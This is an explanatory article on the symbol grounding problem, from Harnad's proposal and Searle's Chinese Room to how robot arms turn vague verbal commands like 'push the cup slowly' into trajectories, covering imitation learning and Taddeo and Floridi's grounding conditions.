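# The symbol grounding problem and the translation of verbal commands into continuous movement

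## What is the symbol grounding problem?

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols, such as words, can have meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who interpret the system. The word "cup" printed in a book has meaning for a reader but not for the book. The word may have no meaning for a computer either, even if the computer stores it and prints it in sensible sentences. The name comes from the psychologist Stevan Harnad, whose paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) asked how the meaning of a symbol could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

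The problem began in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, but it has a practical side in robotics. Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put the cup on the shelf. The arm has to turn a few separate words into a continuous movement lasting several seconds, during which every joint has some angle at every moment. Engineers can see whether the arm carries out the command, but they cannot tell by watching whether the words mean anything to the arm, which is the question Harnad raised.

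### Symbol systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, many cognitive scientists held that the mind is a symbol system and that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. To see what this view commits them to, Harnad assembled a definition of a symbol system from the founding work on computation. The definition has eight conditions, a few of which matter most.

A symbol system contains physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as scratches on paper, holes in a tape, or events in a computer. Explicit rules, themselves written in tokens, govern how tokens combine into strings and how one string replaces another, based only on the tokens' shapes. A person can assign meanings to the tokens so that the whole system makes sense, including strings that nobody has yet produced. For example, a program that turns "2 + 3" into "5" uses only the shapes of the marks. People read the result as addition, and that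 reading also fits all the other sums the program can do.

Harnad made his definition of a symbol system deliberately strict. He wanted to reserve the word "symbolic" for this technical sense, because almost anything can be interpreted as following some rule. A thermostat, for example, behaves as if it followed a rule about switching on the furnace below 70 degrees. It is not a symbol system by his definition, because the rule is not written down anywhere inside it and it has no parts that could recombine into other rules.

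The problem is that a system can meet the condition about interpretation without having any meaning itself. Somebody only has to be able to read a consistent meaning into it. Since the rules respond only to shape, they would run exactly the same way if the reader interpreted the symbols differently, or if there were no reader.

### The Chinese Room

Harnad first illustrated the problem with an argument that the philosopher John Searle had published ten years earlier. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) attacked what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a set of programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, a reader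 will say no, although the story doesn't state this, and Schank's programs could give answers of this sort.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch and then a third, along with English rules for matching characters with other characters and for handing certain characters back. He identifies the characters only by their shapes. Without his knowing, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and a set of questions, and call what he returns answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running these rules as a program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

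One reply is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and scratch paper, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand. Defenders of the reply argue that something in his head might understand even if he does not, and one of them compared the case to multiple personality, but Harnad sided with Searle.

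Another reply, which bears directly on movement, is to put the program in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can see, walk about and hammer nails. Searle repeats his argument with himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he follows the rules as before and cannot tell which characters these are. If this is right, a robot could carry out every command it was given without understanding any of them.

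Harnad drew a fairly narrow conclusion from this, that thinking cannot consist of symbol manipulation alone. The symbols in such a system, like the words in a book, get their meaning from people who already understand them, but the meanings in a person's head don't depend on anyone else in this way.

### The dictionary

Harnad's own example has two versions. In the easier one, a person has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each unknown word is defined by more unknown words, and looking those up leads to still more. Harnad calls this difficult rather than impossible, since people who decipher ancient scripts manage something close to it. They can do so because they already have a first language and experience of the world, and can guess what an ancient people probably wrote about.

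Now suppose that the learner has no first language and must learn Chinese from the same dictionary. Harnad thinks this cannot be done, and this is the version that resembles the position of a purely symbolic model of the mind. He adds in a footnote that the task would be just as impossible if the learner had all of Chinese literature, including computer programs.

Harnad and several colleagues later formalized the example in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé et al., 2014), which treats four English dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. A learner who knows a starting set of words can learn a new word if every word in its definition is in the set or can be learned from it. The starting set is enough to learn the rest of the dictionary if it includes at least one word from every closed loop of definitions.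 If the set has no word from some loop, the learner can't learn any of the words in that loop from definitions alone.

The smallest such sets came to about 1% of a dictionary, or several hundred words in a learner's dictionary of 69,223. Each dictionary has a huge number of these minimal sets, so no single list of words is special. The analysis leaves out grammatical words such as "if" and "off", ignores word order and keeps only the first meaning of each word, so the 1% describes the structure of dictionaries and is not a guide to teaching a language. It does show that some words, though few, would have to get their meaning from outside the dictionary, but it does not explain how.

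Supporters of the symbolic theory answered that the symbols could be connected to the world "in the right way". In their view, the mind is a self-contained symbol processor, and cameras and other devices plug into it from outside. Harnad thought the phrase "in the right way" concealed nearly the whole problem, because picking out the objects and events that a word refers to is most of what a mind has to do. If every word in the dictionary were already connected to the world in the right way, the definitions would hardly be needed.

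### Harnad's proposed solution

His own proposal builds up from the senses and starts by distinguishing two abilities. Discriminating means judging whether two things are the same or different, and how different they are. Identifying means naming a thing's category. A person can see that two animals differ without knowing what either one is.

Harnad proposes that we discriminate between inputs using iconic representations, or icons. An icon is an internal copy of the pattern that an object projects onto the senses, and it preserves the pattern's shape. When we see horses, for example, the icons are analogues of the many outlines that horses project onto the retina. We can compare two inputs by superimposing their icons and registering how much they differ, without needing an observer inside the head to look at them.

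However, icons cannot identify anything. A horse produces a different icon from every angle and distance and in every posture, and the icons of horses shade continuously into those of mules and donkeys, with no boundary between them. Overlaying icons might be enough if the world contained only a few kinds of thing, with wide gaps between them. In the actual world, a system that holds only icons can determine whether an animal looks more like a second animal than a third, but it cannot name any of them.

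So identification needs something more selective, which Harnad calls a categorical representation. It is a filtered version of the icon that keeps only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things people might confuse with them. Evolution may have supplied a few of these filters, but it could hardly have supplied one for every category people would need, so they have to learn most of them from experience.

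Once a system has a filter for horses, it can attach a name to the filter's output. The name "horse" is an arbitrary token, but the presence of a horse triggers it through a causal chain from the animal to the sense organ to the filter, without an interpreter. Harnad cautions that an icon no more means a horse than a camera image does, and that a stock of category names is only "an inert taxonomy" until the names can combine into statements.

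Combination is the last step. Suppose that a person has learned from experience to identify horses, and has learned to identify stripes in the same way. Then a new symbol can come from the two names alone:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who has never seen a zebra could now recognise one at first sight. The new symbol inherits its grounding, meaning its connection to the things it stands for, from the two older symbols, which are grounded through perception. Harnad thinks the rest of the language can be built by combining a basic stock of such names with a few logical words such as "not" and "and", as in a dictionary where some of the words are already grounded.

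He argues that some words must be basic, but he doesn't insist that "horse" is one of them. The first filters don't have to be right either. People might learn "gold" from shiny yellow metal, then come across fool's gold and have to find better features for the same word.

Harnad proposed that neural networks, which were regaining popularity at the time, could find the right features. A network would receive icons with feedback about their correct names, and would adjust the strengths of its connections until it could sort the confusable cases. He thought networks could link names to objects but could not combine the names by rule into new statements. Symbol systems could combine names but lacked the link to objects. He therefore described a hybrid in which the symbols do not form a separate module. What the system may do with "horse" depends on both the arbitrary shape of the word and the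 non-arbitrary shape of the filters and icons underneath it.

Philosophers objected that all the things people call games, or all the views of all horses, may share no feature for the filter to find. Harnad replied that nobody had yet looked properly, since introspection was a poor way of looking and learning algorithms were new. Neural networks now routinely name the objects in photographs. This supports him on the narrow point that sensory categories can be learned, though the features these networks rely on need not be the clean invariants he had in mind.

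Harnad ends by proposing that a system's meanings are its own if it satisfies the definition of a symbol system and can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He adds that meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee that anything in the system experiences meaning as people do. The paper is a sketch without a working model, and philosophers and roboticists later proposed stricter conditions for a solution. The zebra is also an easy example, because it is visible and its definition simply combines two visible features.

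### What the footnotes say about movement

Harnad lists six things that people can do with the objects around them, including manipulating them, but writes in footnote 12, attached to the word "manipulate", that "motor skills will not be explicitly considered here". He says motor skills are no doubt as important as perceptual skills, and assumes that the main features of the sensory account will carry over to them. He also says that much of motor skill may not be cognitive at all, and may depend on innate patterns and sensory feedback.

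The footnote makes a large assumption. Identifying a horse means matching a great many possible images to one name, whereas obeying a command means producing one particular movement out of the many that would satisfy the words. The horse example does not show that the account also works in this second direction, and researchers did not try inherited grounding on movements until some years later.

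In footnote 10, Harnad says that symbol grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for people who want to model the mind, not for artificial intelligence in general. If a machine can do its job by manipulating symbols, as an automated dictionary might, the symbols need not mean anything to it. He allows that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. An engineer can therefore care about grounding for purely practical reasons, and can succeed by practical standards without settling whether the symbols mean anything to the machine.

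Footnote 13 introduces the Total Turing Test. Alan Turing's original test was a written conversation. If a judge cannot tell the machine from a person, however long they converse, the judge has no good reason to deny that the machine thinks. Harnad objects that the test's inputs and outputs are only symbols. In his version, the candidate must also do everything that real people can do in the world of objects and people, and people must be unable to tell the difference (Harnad, 1991, *Other Bodies, Other Minds*). He suspects that a machine without these bodily abilities would fail the written test too. His loose evidence is that many species can act in the world without language, but he knows of none that has language and cannot act. His later paper *Minds, Machines and Turing* labels the written test T2 and the robotic test T3.

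Harnad also thinks that T3 escapes the Chinese Room. Searle's argument works because a man can do everything that a symbol-manipulating program does and then report that he understood nothing. But seeing starts with light striking a sensor, which is a physical event and not a step in a program, so a man who receives only the characters that come out of the camera has not done everything the robot does. Searle would say that the missing part contributes nothing to understanding. The two therefore disagree about whether sensors and motors are part of the system that understands or are only attached to it, and no thought experiment about the man in the room will settle that. Harnad concedes that passing T3 would not prove that a machine has a mind. It would give people the same grounds for believing that it has one as they have for believing that other people do.

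### Some robotics vocabulary

Robotics has its own terms for what happens between a command and a movement. For example, *SmolVLA* (2025) describes the Franka Emika Panda, a research arm, as having seven degrees of freedom. In practice, this means the arm has seven joints, and their angles fix its posture.

Suppose that the arm is to lift a cup of tea onto a shelf. Its path is the series of postures it passes through. A **trajectory** adds the timing. *Online Generation of Collision-Free Trajectories in Dynamic Environments* (2026) formally defines it as a continuous function that assigns a posture to every moment of the movement. The arm can follow the same path slowly or with a jerk that spills the tea, and these are different trajectories. When contact matters, as when the gripper closes on the cup, a full description also includes forces. Machine-learning authors sometimes use the word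 differently. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), a trajectory is the recorded list of situations and actions in one run of a task.

A **policy** is the rule that selects the arm's next movement based on current readings from its cameras and joint sensors and, if there is one, the instruction. Today this rule is usually a trained neural network. The arm applies it many times during a single lift, and the resulting movements make up its trajectory. Often the policy assigns probabilities to the possible movements, and the arm carries out one sampled from them.

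A **demonstration** is a recorded example of the task. Typically a person steers the arm by remote control while a computer stores the sensor readings and what the person made the arm do at each instant. If the arm is meant to follow verbal commands, the record also includes an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf".

**Imitation learning** means training a policy to reproduce demonstrated movements. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the training program adjusts the network to make the person's recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy. It does this by minimising the average of −log π(*a* | *h*, *g*) over the recorded data, where π is the policy, *a* the person's action, *h* the sensor readings up to then and *g* the task. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the usual reason for using imitation learning, which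 is that showing a robot what to do can be easier and safer than programming it or writing a formula that scores good behaviour. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which few people could put into numbers but most can show. The same survey warns that a policy can match its demonstrations closely and still fail on the real arm if the arm gets into situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

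*TeleDex* (2026), which presents a system for steering robots by remote control, reports an experiment that used 120 recorded demonstrations of a simulated robot picking up a banana and then an orange and putting them on a plate. A plain network learned the task from these demonstrations by behaviour cloning, using camera images and readings of the robot's own posture. It completed the task in 16 of 20 trials. The network received no verbal command, because there was only one task to do.

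## Why is a verbal command hard to turn into a movement?

Harnad assumed that his account of naming would also apply to movement, although naming turns images into words and obeying a command turns words into movement. A system that names horses can discard whatever varies between images, such as the angle, the distance and the animal's posture, but a system that obeys a command has to supply the angles, distances and postures itself.

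Suppose a robot arm with seven joints is given the command "push the cup slowly to the left". If the movement lasts four seconds and each joint needs a new target position 50 times a second, the robot has to turn this seven-word command into 7 × 50 × 4 = 1,400 numbers.

The figure of 1,400 overstates the gap somewhat. An arm can't jump from one posture to another, so each target lies close to the one before. A few numbers can describe a smooth push fairly well, such as its start and end points, its duration and the gripper's height above the table. However, the command doesn't contain those numbers either.

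### More joints than the task needs

Even a complete path for the gripper would not determine how the joints move. It takes three numbers to specify the gripper's position and three more to specify its orientation, so an arm with seven joints generally has one more than it needs and can swing its elbow while the gripper stays still. *Human arm redundancy* calls any limb or robot arm "redundant" if it has more degrees of freedom than its task requires.

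The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein made redundancy a central problem in the study of human movement. He observed that a blacksmith's hammer follows a more repeatable path than the joints of the person swinging it. *A process account of the uncontrolled manifold structure of joint space variance* notes that his original report had problems, but later experiments found the same pattern. *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal* (Latash, 2012) reviews many of them. In a simple case, a person presses with both index fingers to produce a constant total force. One finger can press harder if the other presses less, and in coordinated movements of this kind most of the variation between attempts leaves the total unchanged.

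Redundancy may not be a difficulty. *A process account* points out that the nervous system could be built to produce one particular solution, in which case the others would matter only to scientists. Engineers can do the same with a robot. Bossens and Evers (2022) observe in *Trust in Language Grounding* that a deterministic policy, which has no randomness, produces a single behaviour for each instruction in a given context.

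A good choice of joint angles in one situation may be a bad one in another. Latash describes a study of quick-draw pistol shooting in which the experimenters stretched a rubber band across the shooter's elbow. Most people hit the target on their first attempt because the band mainly disturbed combinations of joint angles that did not affect the aim. For this reason he prefers to call the extra joints an abundance. They allow someone carrying a mug of coffee to open a door by pressing the handle with the elbow of the same arm.

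These findings support Harnad's assumption up to a point. The path of the hammer, or the total force of two fingers, stays constant while the details vary, like the features his filters would use to pick out horses. Pushes may have constant features too, and a system could learn to recognise them. But a filter for pushes can only check a movement that already exists, so it can't produce one.

### What the words leave out

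The command "push the cup" doesn't specify force, height, distance or grip. If a robot's gripper is too high, the cup may tip over, and if it presses too lightly, friction will hold the cup in place. One test of whether a missing detail concerns meaning is whether a person who chose it differently would have misunderstood the command. Someone who pushes the cup near its base understands the words just as well as someone who pushes it halfway up. Choosing the height is therefore a practical problem that requires knowledge of cups and tables more than knowledge of English.

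Speakers rarely notice what a sentence leaves out until they have to specify it for a computer. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2016), in *Generating Simulations of Motion Events from Verbal Descriptions*, turned sentences about balls and boxes into three-dimensional animations. They used linguists' distinction between manner verbs, such as "roll", which describe how something moves, and path verbs, such as "cross", which describe where it goes. "The ball crossed the room" is a complete sentence without a manner, but an animated ball has to slide, roll or bounce, and it needs a position in every frame. The software would not run with any of these values missing, so Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy had to choose a direction and a speed arbitrarily.

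An arbitrary choice can look wrong to a viewer. To find out which values suit which words, Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI for Situated Language Understanding*, used a program called VoxSim to make more than 35,000 animations of events such as sliding a plate or leaning a cup on a book. Eight people compared each animation with two other versions of the same event and picked the best. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict suitable values from a sentence. *Situational Grounding within Multimodal Simulations* (2019) describes the same kind of experiment and gives the example of "put the block next to book", which does not fully specify where the block goes. In these experiments the missing values came from people's judgements about typical events. Using animations also avoided some of the problems a robot faces, since an animated cup can move without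 anyone calculating how hard to push it.

In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed people demonstrations of tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. The more complex the task, the more people compressed their instructions and relied on the listener to work things out from the scene. Xu and Wu then tested three recent robot policies on different wordings of the same tasks. The policies performed fairly well when they had to infer from the scene which object a phrase meant, but much worse when the instruction left out part of the task or combined several steps into one phrase.

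Even fully specified commands did not guarantee success. In this study, such a command names every action, object and destination, so "push the cup to the left edge of the table" counts as fully specified although it gives no speed, force or grip. The policies were more reliable when they received fully specified commands one at a time, and when the arm began each step from a familiar posture.

### How slow is "slowly"?

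The word "slowly" refers to speed without specifying a value. Linguists call words like "slow" and "near" gradable because they place something on a scale relative to a standard that depends on context, so a slow train is still much faster than a fast pedestrian.

A calculation shows how much the word leaves open. When people reach from one point to another, their hands tend to follow a smooth course that the minimum-jerk model describes. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and the model selects the movement with the least squared jerk in total. Patwardhan, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control*, give the resulting formulas. If *D* is the distance, *T* the duration and *u* the fraction of the duration that has passed, then

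position = start + *D*(10*u*³ − 15*u*⁴ + 6*u*⁵)

speed = (*D*/*T*)(30*u*² − 60*u*³ + 30*u*⁴)

The speed rises from zero, peaks halfway through and falls back to zero. Putting *u* = ½ into the second formula gives a peak speed of 1.875 × *D*/*T*. A reach of 0.30 m therefore peaks at 0.56 m/s if it takes one second and at 0.19 m/s if it takes three.

Given the distance and the duration, the model supplies the speed at every moment, so a command needn't describe the whole course of the movement. But "slowly" doesn't specify the duration or the peak speed, or even which of them matters. A push of 0.05 m in one second peaks at 0.09 m/s, half the peak speed of the three-second reach, but takes a third of the time. If the cup is full, acceleration may matter more than either, since sudden acceleration spills the tea. Tripling the duration cuts the peak speed to a third and the peak acceleration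 to a ninth.

"Slowly" means slower than normal, and the normal pace also varies with the task. *A Vexing Question in Motor Control* describes Fitts's law, which holds that a reach takes longer when the target is farther away or smaller. People take longer to put a cup on a coaster than to put it anywhere on the left half of the table, so a three-second movement might be slow for the table and ordinary for the coaster. Someone who says "slowly" may also mainly want the robot to take care, and would be unhappy with a slow push that knocked over a glass. Participants in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018) described a robot moving a cup not only as slow or fast, but also as careful or cautious.

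Words about force work in a similar way. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) gives the example of wiping a surface, which takes vigorous force to remove marker and gentle force to remove almonds.

These choices bear on meaning, unlike the height of the gripper. If a person sent the cup across the table at full speed, we would conclude that they had ignored the word "slowly" or didn't know it. But a robot can move at the right speed without showing that it understands the word. In *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (2019), a programmer's function searches a driving command for words such as "slowly" and sets the robot's speed accordingly. The programmer decided what would count as slow, so the connection between the word and the speed is a clear case of what Harnad called parasitic meaning.

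Appelgren and Lascarides's learner, by contrast, starts without the concepts that words like "gently" and "marker" stand for. It learns which way of acting suits which context by trial and error and from corrections such as "no, gently". Its standard still comes from a teacher, as a child's does, but it connects the word to its own actions and their results, which is closer to what Harnad was asking for.

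Speakers can avoid some of the vagueness by using numbers. *OVITA* (2025) presents a system for adjusting a robot's trajectory through language. According to the paper, the system supports precise corrections such as "Go left by 0.3", which earlier systems did not. The number specifies the distance, provided everyone agrees on the unit. It does not specify the timing, and people seldom use metres per second when giving each other instructions.

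### Where pushing ends and shoving begins

A shove is roughly a hard, abrupt push. Suppose an arm pushes a cup a hundred times, a little harder and more abruptly each time. The first movement is clearly a push and the last is clearly a shove, but no single step in between turns the push into a shove.

Harnad faced the same continuity in images of horses and donkeys, and relied on his filters to find features that separate them. Separating animals is easier than separating pushes from shoves, because animals mostly fall into distinct kinds even where their images overlap, while every force between a push and a shove is physically possible.

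Other verbs have sharper boundaries. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy distinguish sliding, rolling and hopping by how the object touches the ground. A sliding box keeps the same part of its surface on the floor, a rolling ball keeps changing which part touches it, and a hopping object repeatedly leaves the floor and lands again. The two researchers propose that at least one physical feature separates any two motion verbs, though they allow that this may be too strong. "Push" and "shove" fit the proposal less well because the features that separate them come in degrees.

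The vague boundary between a push and a shove is in one respect easier to handle for a robot that has to act than for one that has to name what it sees. A system that labels other people's movements must deal with borderline cases, while a robot told to push a cup can choose a clear example of a push. It still has to know which movements are clear examples, and if it gets this wrong, it has misunderstood the verb. Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky imagine a mother who says "pass me that plate" to her son, who throws it at her. The plate reaches her, but he clearly interprets "pass" differently from her.

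### One sentence, several phases

To push a cup to the left, the gripper has to be on its right. If the arm starts on the left side of the cup, it must first move right, opposite to the commanded direction. It then lowers the gripper, makes contact, pushes, stops and withdraws. "To the left" describes the motion of the cup, and it fits the gripper only during the push. If the command includes "slowly", that presumably applies to the push too, and the arm may approach at its usual speed. *AntiGrounding* (2025) makes a similar point about pouring water into a bowl. The cup has to approach with enough clearance, line up with the bowl and rotate at the right stage, and a path that avoids every collision can still miss the bowl.

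A learner has to work out which words go with which part of the movement. Barrett, Bronikowski and colleagues (2015), in *Robot Language Learning, Generation, and Comprehension*, studied this with a small driving robot. A person steered it around objects such as chairs and traffic cones, following instructions made of phrases like "towards the stool" and "behind the chair". The robot logged its path as positions sampled 50 times a second. Many points on the path matched no phrase, several phrases could be true of the same point, and nobody marked where one phrase ended and the next began. The researchers' program estimated both what the words meant and which points each phrase described, adjusting each estimate to fit the other.

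The system worked well within its limits. Human judges compared the program's descriptions with the paths they described, and the robot's routes with the commands it was given, and rated them 94.6% correct on average. But the vocabulary had only six nouns and six prepositions, and the robot moved on a flat floor without touching anything. The researchers also decided in advance to measure directions from the way the robot faced before it set off, so "left" had only one meaning. For a robot arm facing its user across a table, the user's left is the robot's right. Choosing the wrong side is a misunderstanding of the command, not just clumsy execution like lowering the gripper a moment too early.

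The right movement also depends on the body that makes it. The 1,400 numbers that push a cup with one arm would be useless to an arm with six joints or a longer forearm. A more abstract description of the movement does carry over between bodies. Patwardhan and colleagues had 13 people, three of them with an upper-limb difference, move a cursor to targets either by reaching, in some cases with a prosthesis, or by tensing forearm muscles monitored by an ultrasound probe. The cursor's speed rose and fell smoothly in every condition. This held even when participants could not see the cursor, though they landed farther from the target. The sample was small and the movements were simple, but the results suggest that people can plan the course of a movement in much the same form for different bodies.

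Even for one body, a short phrase calls for different movements in different scenes. *RT-H* (2024) presents a robot policy that uses phrases such as "move arm left" as an intermediate step. The same phrase led the arm to bring a packet of oatmeal exactly above a bowl in one scene and to fit a lid onto a jar in another. *RT-H* concludes that designing a single "move arm left" routine to cover such cases would be immensely challenging.

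Finally, the cup may stick, turn or slide too far, and an arm that only played back its 1,400 numbers would continue without correcting for it. Barrett and colleagues' robot avoided this by comparing its estimated position with its planned path as it drove, and adjusting its wheels. Responding to new words during a movement is harder. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (2024) found that the methods it reviewed updated their commands only one to three times a second, which was too slow to react to "move to the left" followed by "okay, stop". In the three-second version of the 0.30 m movement, the cup travels about 17 cm during the middle second, so with one update a second it could cover more than half the distance before "stop" had any effect.

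Making corrections quickly is an engineering problem, but what needs correcting can depend on the verb. In VoxSim, sliding an object to a place requires keeping it on the surface throughout. If the animated character lifts or drops the object, the slide stops and remains incomplete. Likewise, a person who carried the cup through the air to the left would not have pushed it, even if it ended up in the right place.

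### Choosing among the possible movements

Because many movements would satisfy a command, researchers often describe the task in terms of probability. Given the words *w* and the scene *s*, the robot needs a distribution *p*(τ | *w*, *s*) over trajectories τ, with high probability on those that suit both the words and the scene. It then carries out one of them. *Cross-Modal Instructions for Robot Motion Generation* (2025) states its problem in nearly this form. Its instructions combine text with arrows and lines drawn on a picture, and it represents the scene with several camera views.

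The notation makes it easier to say how far Harnad's assumption holds. By Bayes's rule,

*p*(τ | *w*, *s*) ∝ *p*(*w* | τ, *s*) × *p*(τ | *s*)

The term *p*(*w* | τ, *s*) is the probability that someone would use these words for a given movement. Estimating it is a recognition task, and filters like Harnad's could help. The term *p*(τ | *s*) is the probability of the movement before anyone has spoken, which is low for a path that goes through the table. Harnad's account of naming has no such term, and it gives no method for finding a good movement among all the possible ones. *AntiGrounding* fills these gaps by generating short candidate trajectories, filtering them in a simulator, and showing pictures of the rest to a network trained on images and text, which rates how well they suit the task.

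Most imitation learning skips this decomposition and trains a policy directly on demonstrations, but then the variety of good movements causes trouble of its own. Suppose that a vase 10 cm wide stands in the way of the cup. In one demonstration a person steers the cup past it on the left, 10 cm from the centre of the vase, and in another they pass it on the right at the same distance. The words and the scene are identical. Let *a* be the sideways position that the policy outputs for the moment when the cup is level with the vase, with the left at −0.10 m and the right at +0.10 m. If training minimises the average squared error, it minimises

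½[(*a* + 0.10)² + (*a* − 0.10)²] = *a*² + 0.01

The error is smallest at *a* = 0, the centre of the vase. Copying either demonstration exactly would avoid the vase but give twice the error, 0.02. More demonstrations would not necessarily help. If seven out of ten went to the right, the output with the smallest error would be 4 cm right of centre, and the cup would still hit the vase.

Averaging two sets of joint angles that each reach a target can give a set that misses it, even when nothing is in the way. For example, an arm that moves in a plane and has two links, each 0.40 m long, can touch a point 0.40 m straight ahead with its elbow bent to the left or to the right. Averaging the joint angles of these two postures straightens the arm and puts its tip 0.80 m ahead, 0.40 m past the point.

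Averaging does no harm in recognition, at least in clear cases, because a thousand different images of horses are all labeled "horse". In execution, correct demonstrations can disagree, so averaging them can fail. The policy may avoid this failure if a small disturbance moves the cup to one side early on, because the situation then resembles one demonstration more than the other, but an engineer can't count on that.

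The collision happens because the network is asked for a single compromise answer. Both demonstrations obeyed the words, so we can't infer from it whether the robot understood them. Squared error is equivalent to the −log π of behaviour cloning when the policy's distribution is a single bell curve of fixed width, and one bell curve cannot peak on both sides of a vase. Engineers can instead train a network to represent several peaks and sample a movement from one of them, as flow matching does in many current robot policies. *Cross-Modal Instructions* has the robot follow the mean of its distribution. This is reasonable if the user has drawn an arrow around one side of the vase, because the remaining trajectories are then close enough together for their average to be safe.

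## What would count as giving a word its meaning through action?

Harnad wanted the meaning of a symbol to belong to the system that uses it, but he did not settle how much help the system may have in acquiring that meaning. A network learning to name horses gets feedback from someone who already knows which animals are horses, and a robot learning to push cups gets its demonstrations, goals and learning program from engineers. The philosophers and roboticists who followed Harnad disagree mainly about which kinds of help a solution may use.

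### The zero semantical commitment condition

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi gave the strictest answer in their 2005 paper *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*. They reviewed fifteen years of attempted solutions and held them all to one requirement, the zero semantical commitment condition, or Z condition. Under this condition, designers may not build meanings into an artificial agent (a robot or program that acts in some environment), and nobody who already understands the symbols may supply meanings from outside. The agent may have sensors, motors, memory and learning procedures, as long as none of these already contains meanings.

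The symbol grounding problem is to explain where meaning comes from, so a solution can't start with some meaning already in place without being circular. Taddeo and Floridi accept that a robot could break this condition and still work well, but its success wouldn't show how a system can come to mean something on its own.

Taddeo and Floridi sort eight proposals into three groups and reject all of them. In the first group, which they call representationalist, the meanings of symbols are categories that the agent extracts from what it perceives. Harnad's scheme belongs to this group, and they object that its neural networks depend on outside help. If a network learns from labelled examples, someone who knows the labels has chosen the examples and corrected the answers. If it learns without labels, its designer must still build in biases and feature detectors, and someone must check afterwards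 whether the groups it found make sense. They ask how a system looking at a white horse could tell, without such help, that having four legs matters and being white does not.

Two later proposals in this group, by Mayo and by Sun, derive the categories from what the agent is trying to do. Mayo's agent forms whatever categories help with its task, and Sun's learns by trial and error which actions achieve its goals. But according to the review, a programmer chose the task and defined success in both cases. Sun suggested that evolution could provide the goals instead, but in simulated evolution the programmer writes the formula that determines which agents survive.

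The second group keeps internal categories but borrows from behaviour-based robotics, which ties sensing closely to action. Davidsson's learner forms concepts from descriptions that a programmer selected. Vogt's robots agree on names for objects they see. Taddeo and Floridi compare this to adding more people to a class that has to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary.

The remaining proposal in the second group, by Rosenstein and Cohen, comes closest to giving words for movements their meaning. Their robot measures its distance from an object at regular intervals. The distances form a curve over time, and encounters that end in the same way tend to have similar curves. Rosenstein and Cohen obtained six typical curves from 100 simulated encounters between agents that pursued or avoided each other. The curves represent categories such as "chase", "contact" and "escape". An agent can match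 an encounter in progress to one of these curves and predict how the encounter will end. Rosenstein and Cohen consider that prediction to be the meaning of the category.

Nobody has to label the curves in advance, but Taddeo and Floridi conclude that this proposal fails too. A programmer decided that the robot would plot distance against time, and in their view, treating sensor readings as points on such a graph is already a semantic step.

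The third group follows the roboticist Rodney Brooks in trying to do without internal representations. In an experiment by Billard and Dautenhahn, eight simulated agents learned words for coloured patches and their locations from a ninth, which already knew the whole vocabulary. In Varshavskaya's experiment, Kismet, a robot head at MIT, learned to utter something like "green" to make its trainer show it a hidden green object. In both experiments the meanings came from a teacher. According to the review, Kismet's "green" is a name for that one object, much as someone might call a black dog Blackie, because a robot without categories cannot extend the word to other green things.

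The verdict on Rosenstein and Cohen is the hardest to defend. The condition allows sensors and procedures, and storing distances in chronological order looks like a procedure. If that already counts as a meaning, it is hard to say what a robot could be allowed to have, since a designer chooses which quantities each sensor measures.

A child would also fail the condition, because children are born with a disposition to learn language and pick up "push" from adults who know the word. Taddeo and Floridi think we may take both for granted in people but not in machines, whose capacity for meaning is what needs explaining. Their condition is therefore a test for theories about the origin of meaning. It is much stricter than the standard we use to judge whether another person understands a word.

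### Action-based semantics

Two years later, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi offered a solution that they believe meets the condition, based on a theory they call action-based semantics. Acting puts an agent into some internal state, and this state can serve as the first meaning of a symbol. Nobody has to supply the state, because it is a physical effect of acting.

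One example is FOTOC, a robot that moves around a laboratory and consists of two machines. The first machine drives, turns and detects light, and each kind of action leaves it in a particular state. The second machine has no direct contact with the laboratory. It receives the first machine's states and attaches symbols to them.

Suppose that FOTOC turns 30 degrees to the left. The first machine enters a certain state, and it may enter the same state after a turn of 15 degrees if its hardware doesn't register the difference. Taddeo and Floridi call the fineness of detail that a machine can register its level of abstraction. The second machine has a coarser level than the first, so it converts the incoming state into a more general one. It then takes an unused symbol from its stock, pairs the symbol with the state and stores the pair. If a later state looks the same to it as a stored one, it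 uses the stored symbol again. The two steps can be written as

state = *f*(*e*)

symbol = *g*(*f*(*e*))

where *e* is an interaction between the robot and its environment. The choice of symbol is arbitrary, but once the pair is in memory, a physical chain leads from the action to the symbol and needs no interpreter.

If the second machine cannot distinguish left turns from right turns, both get the same symbol, which then works as a general word for turning. FOTOC gets this general word because its hardware is imprecise, whereas Harnad's account requires a filter that has learned the right features.

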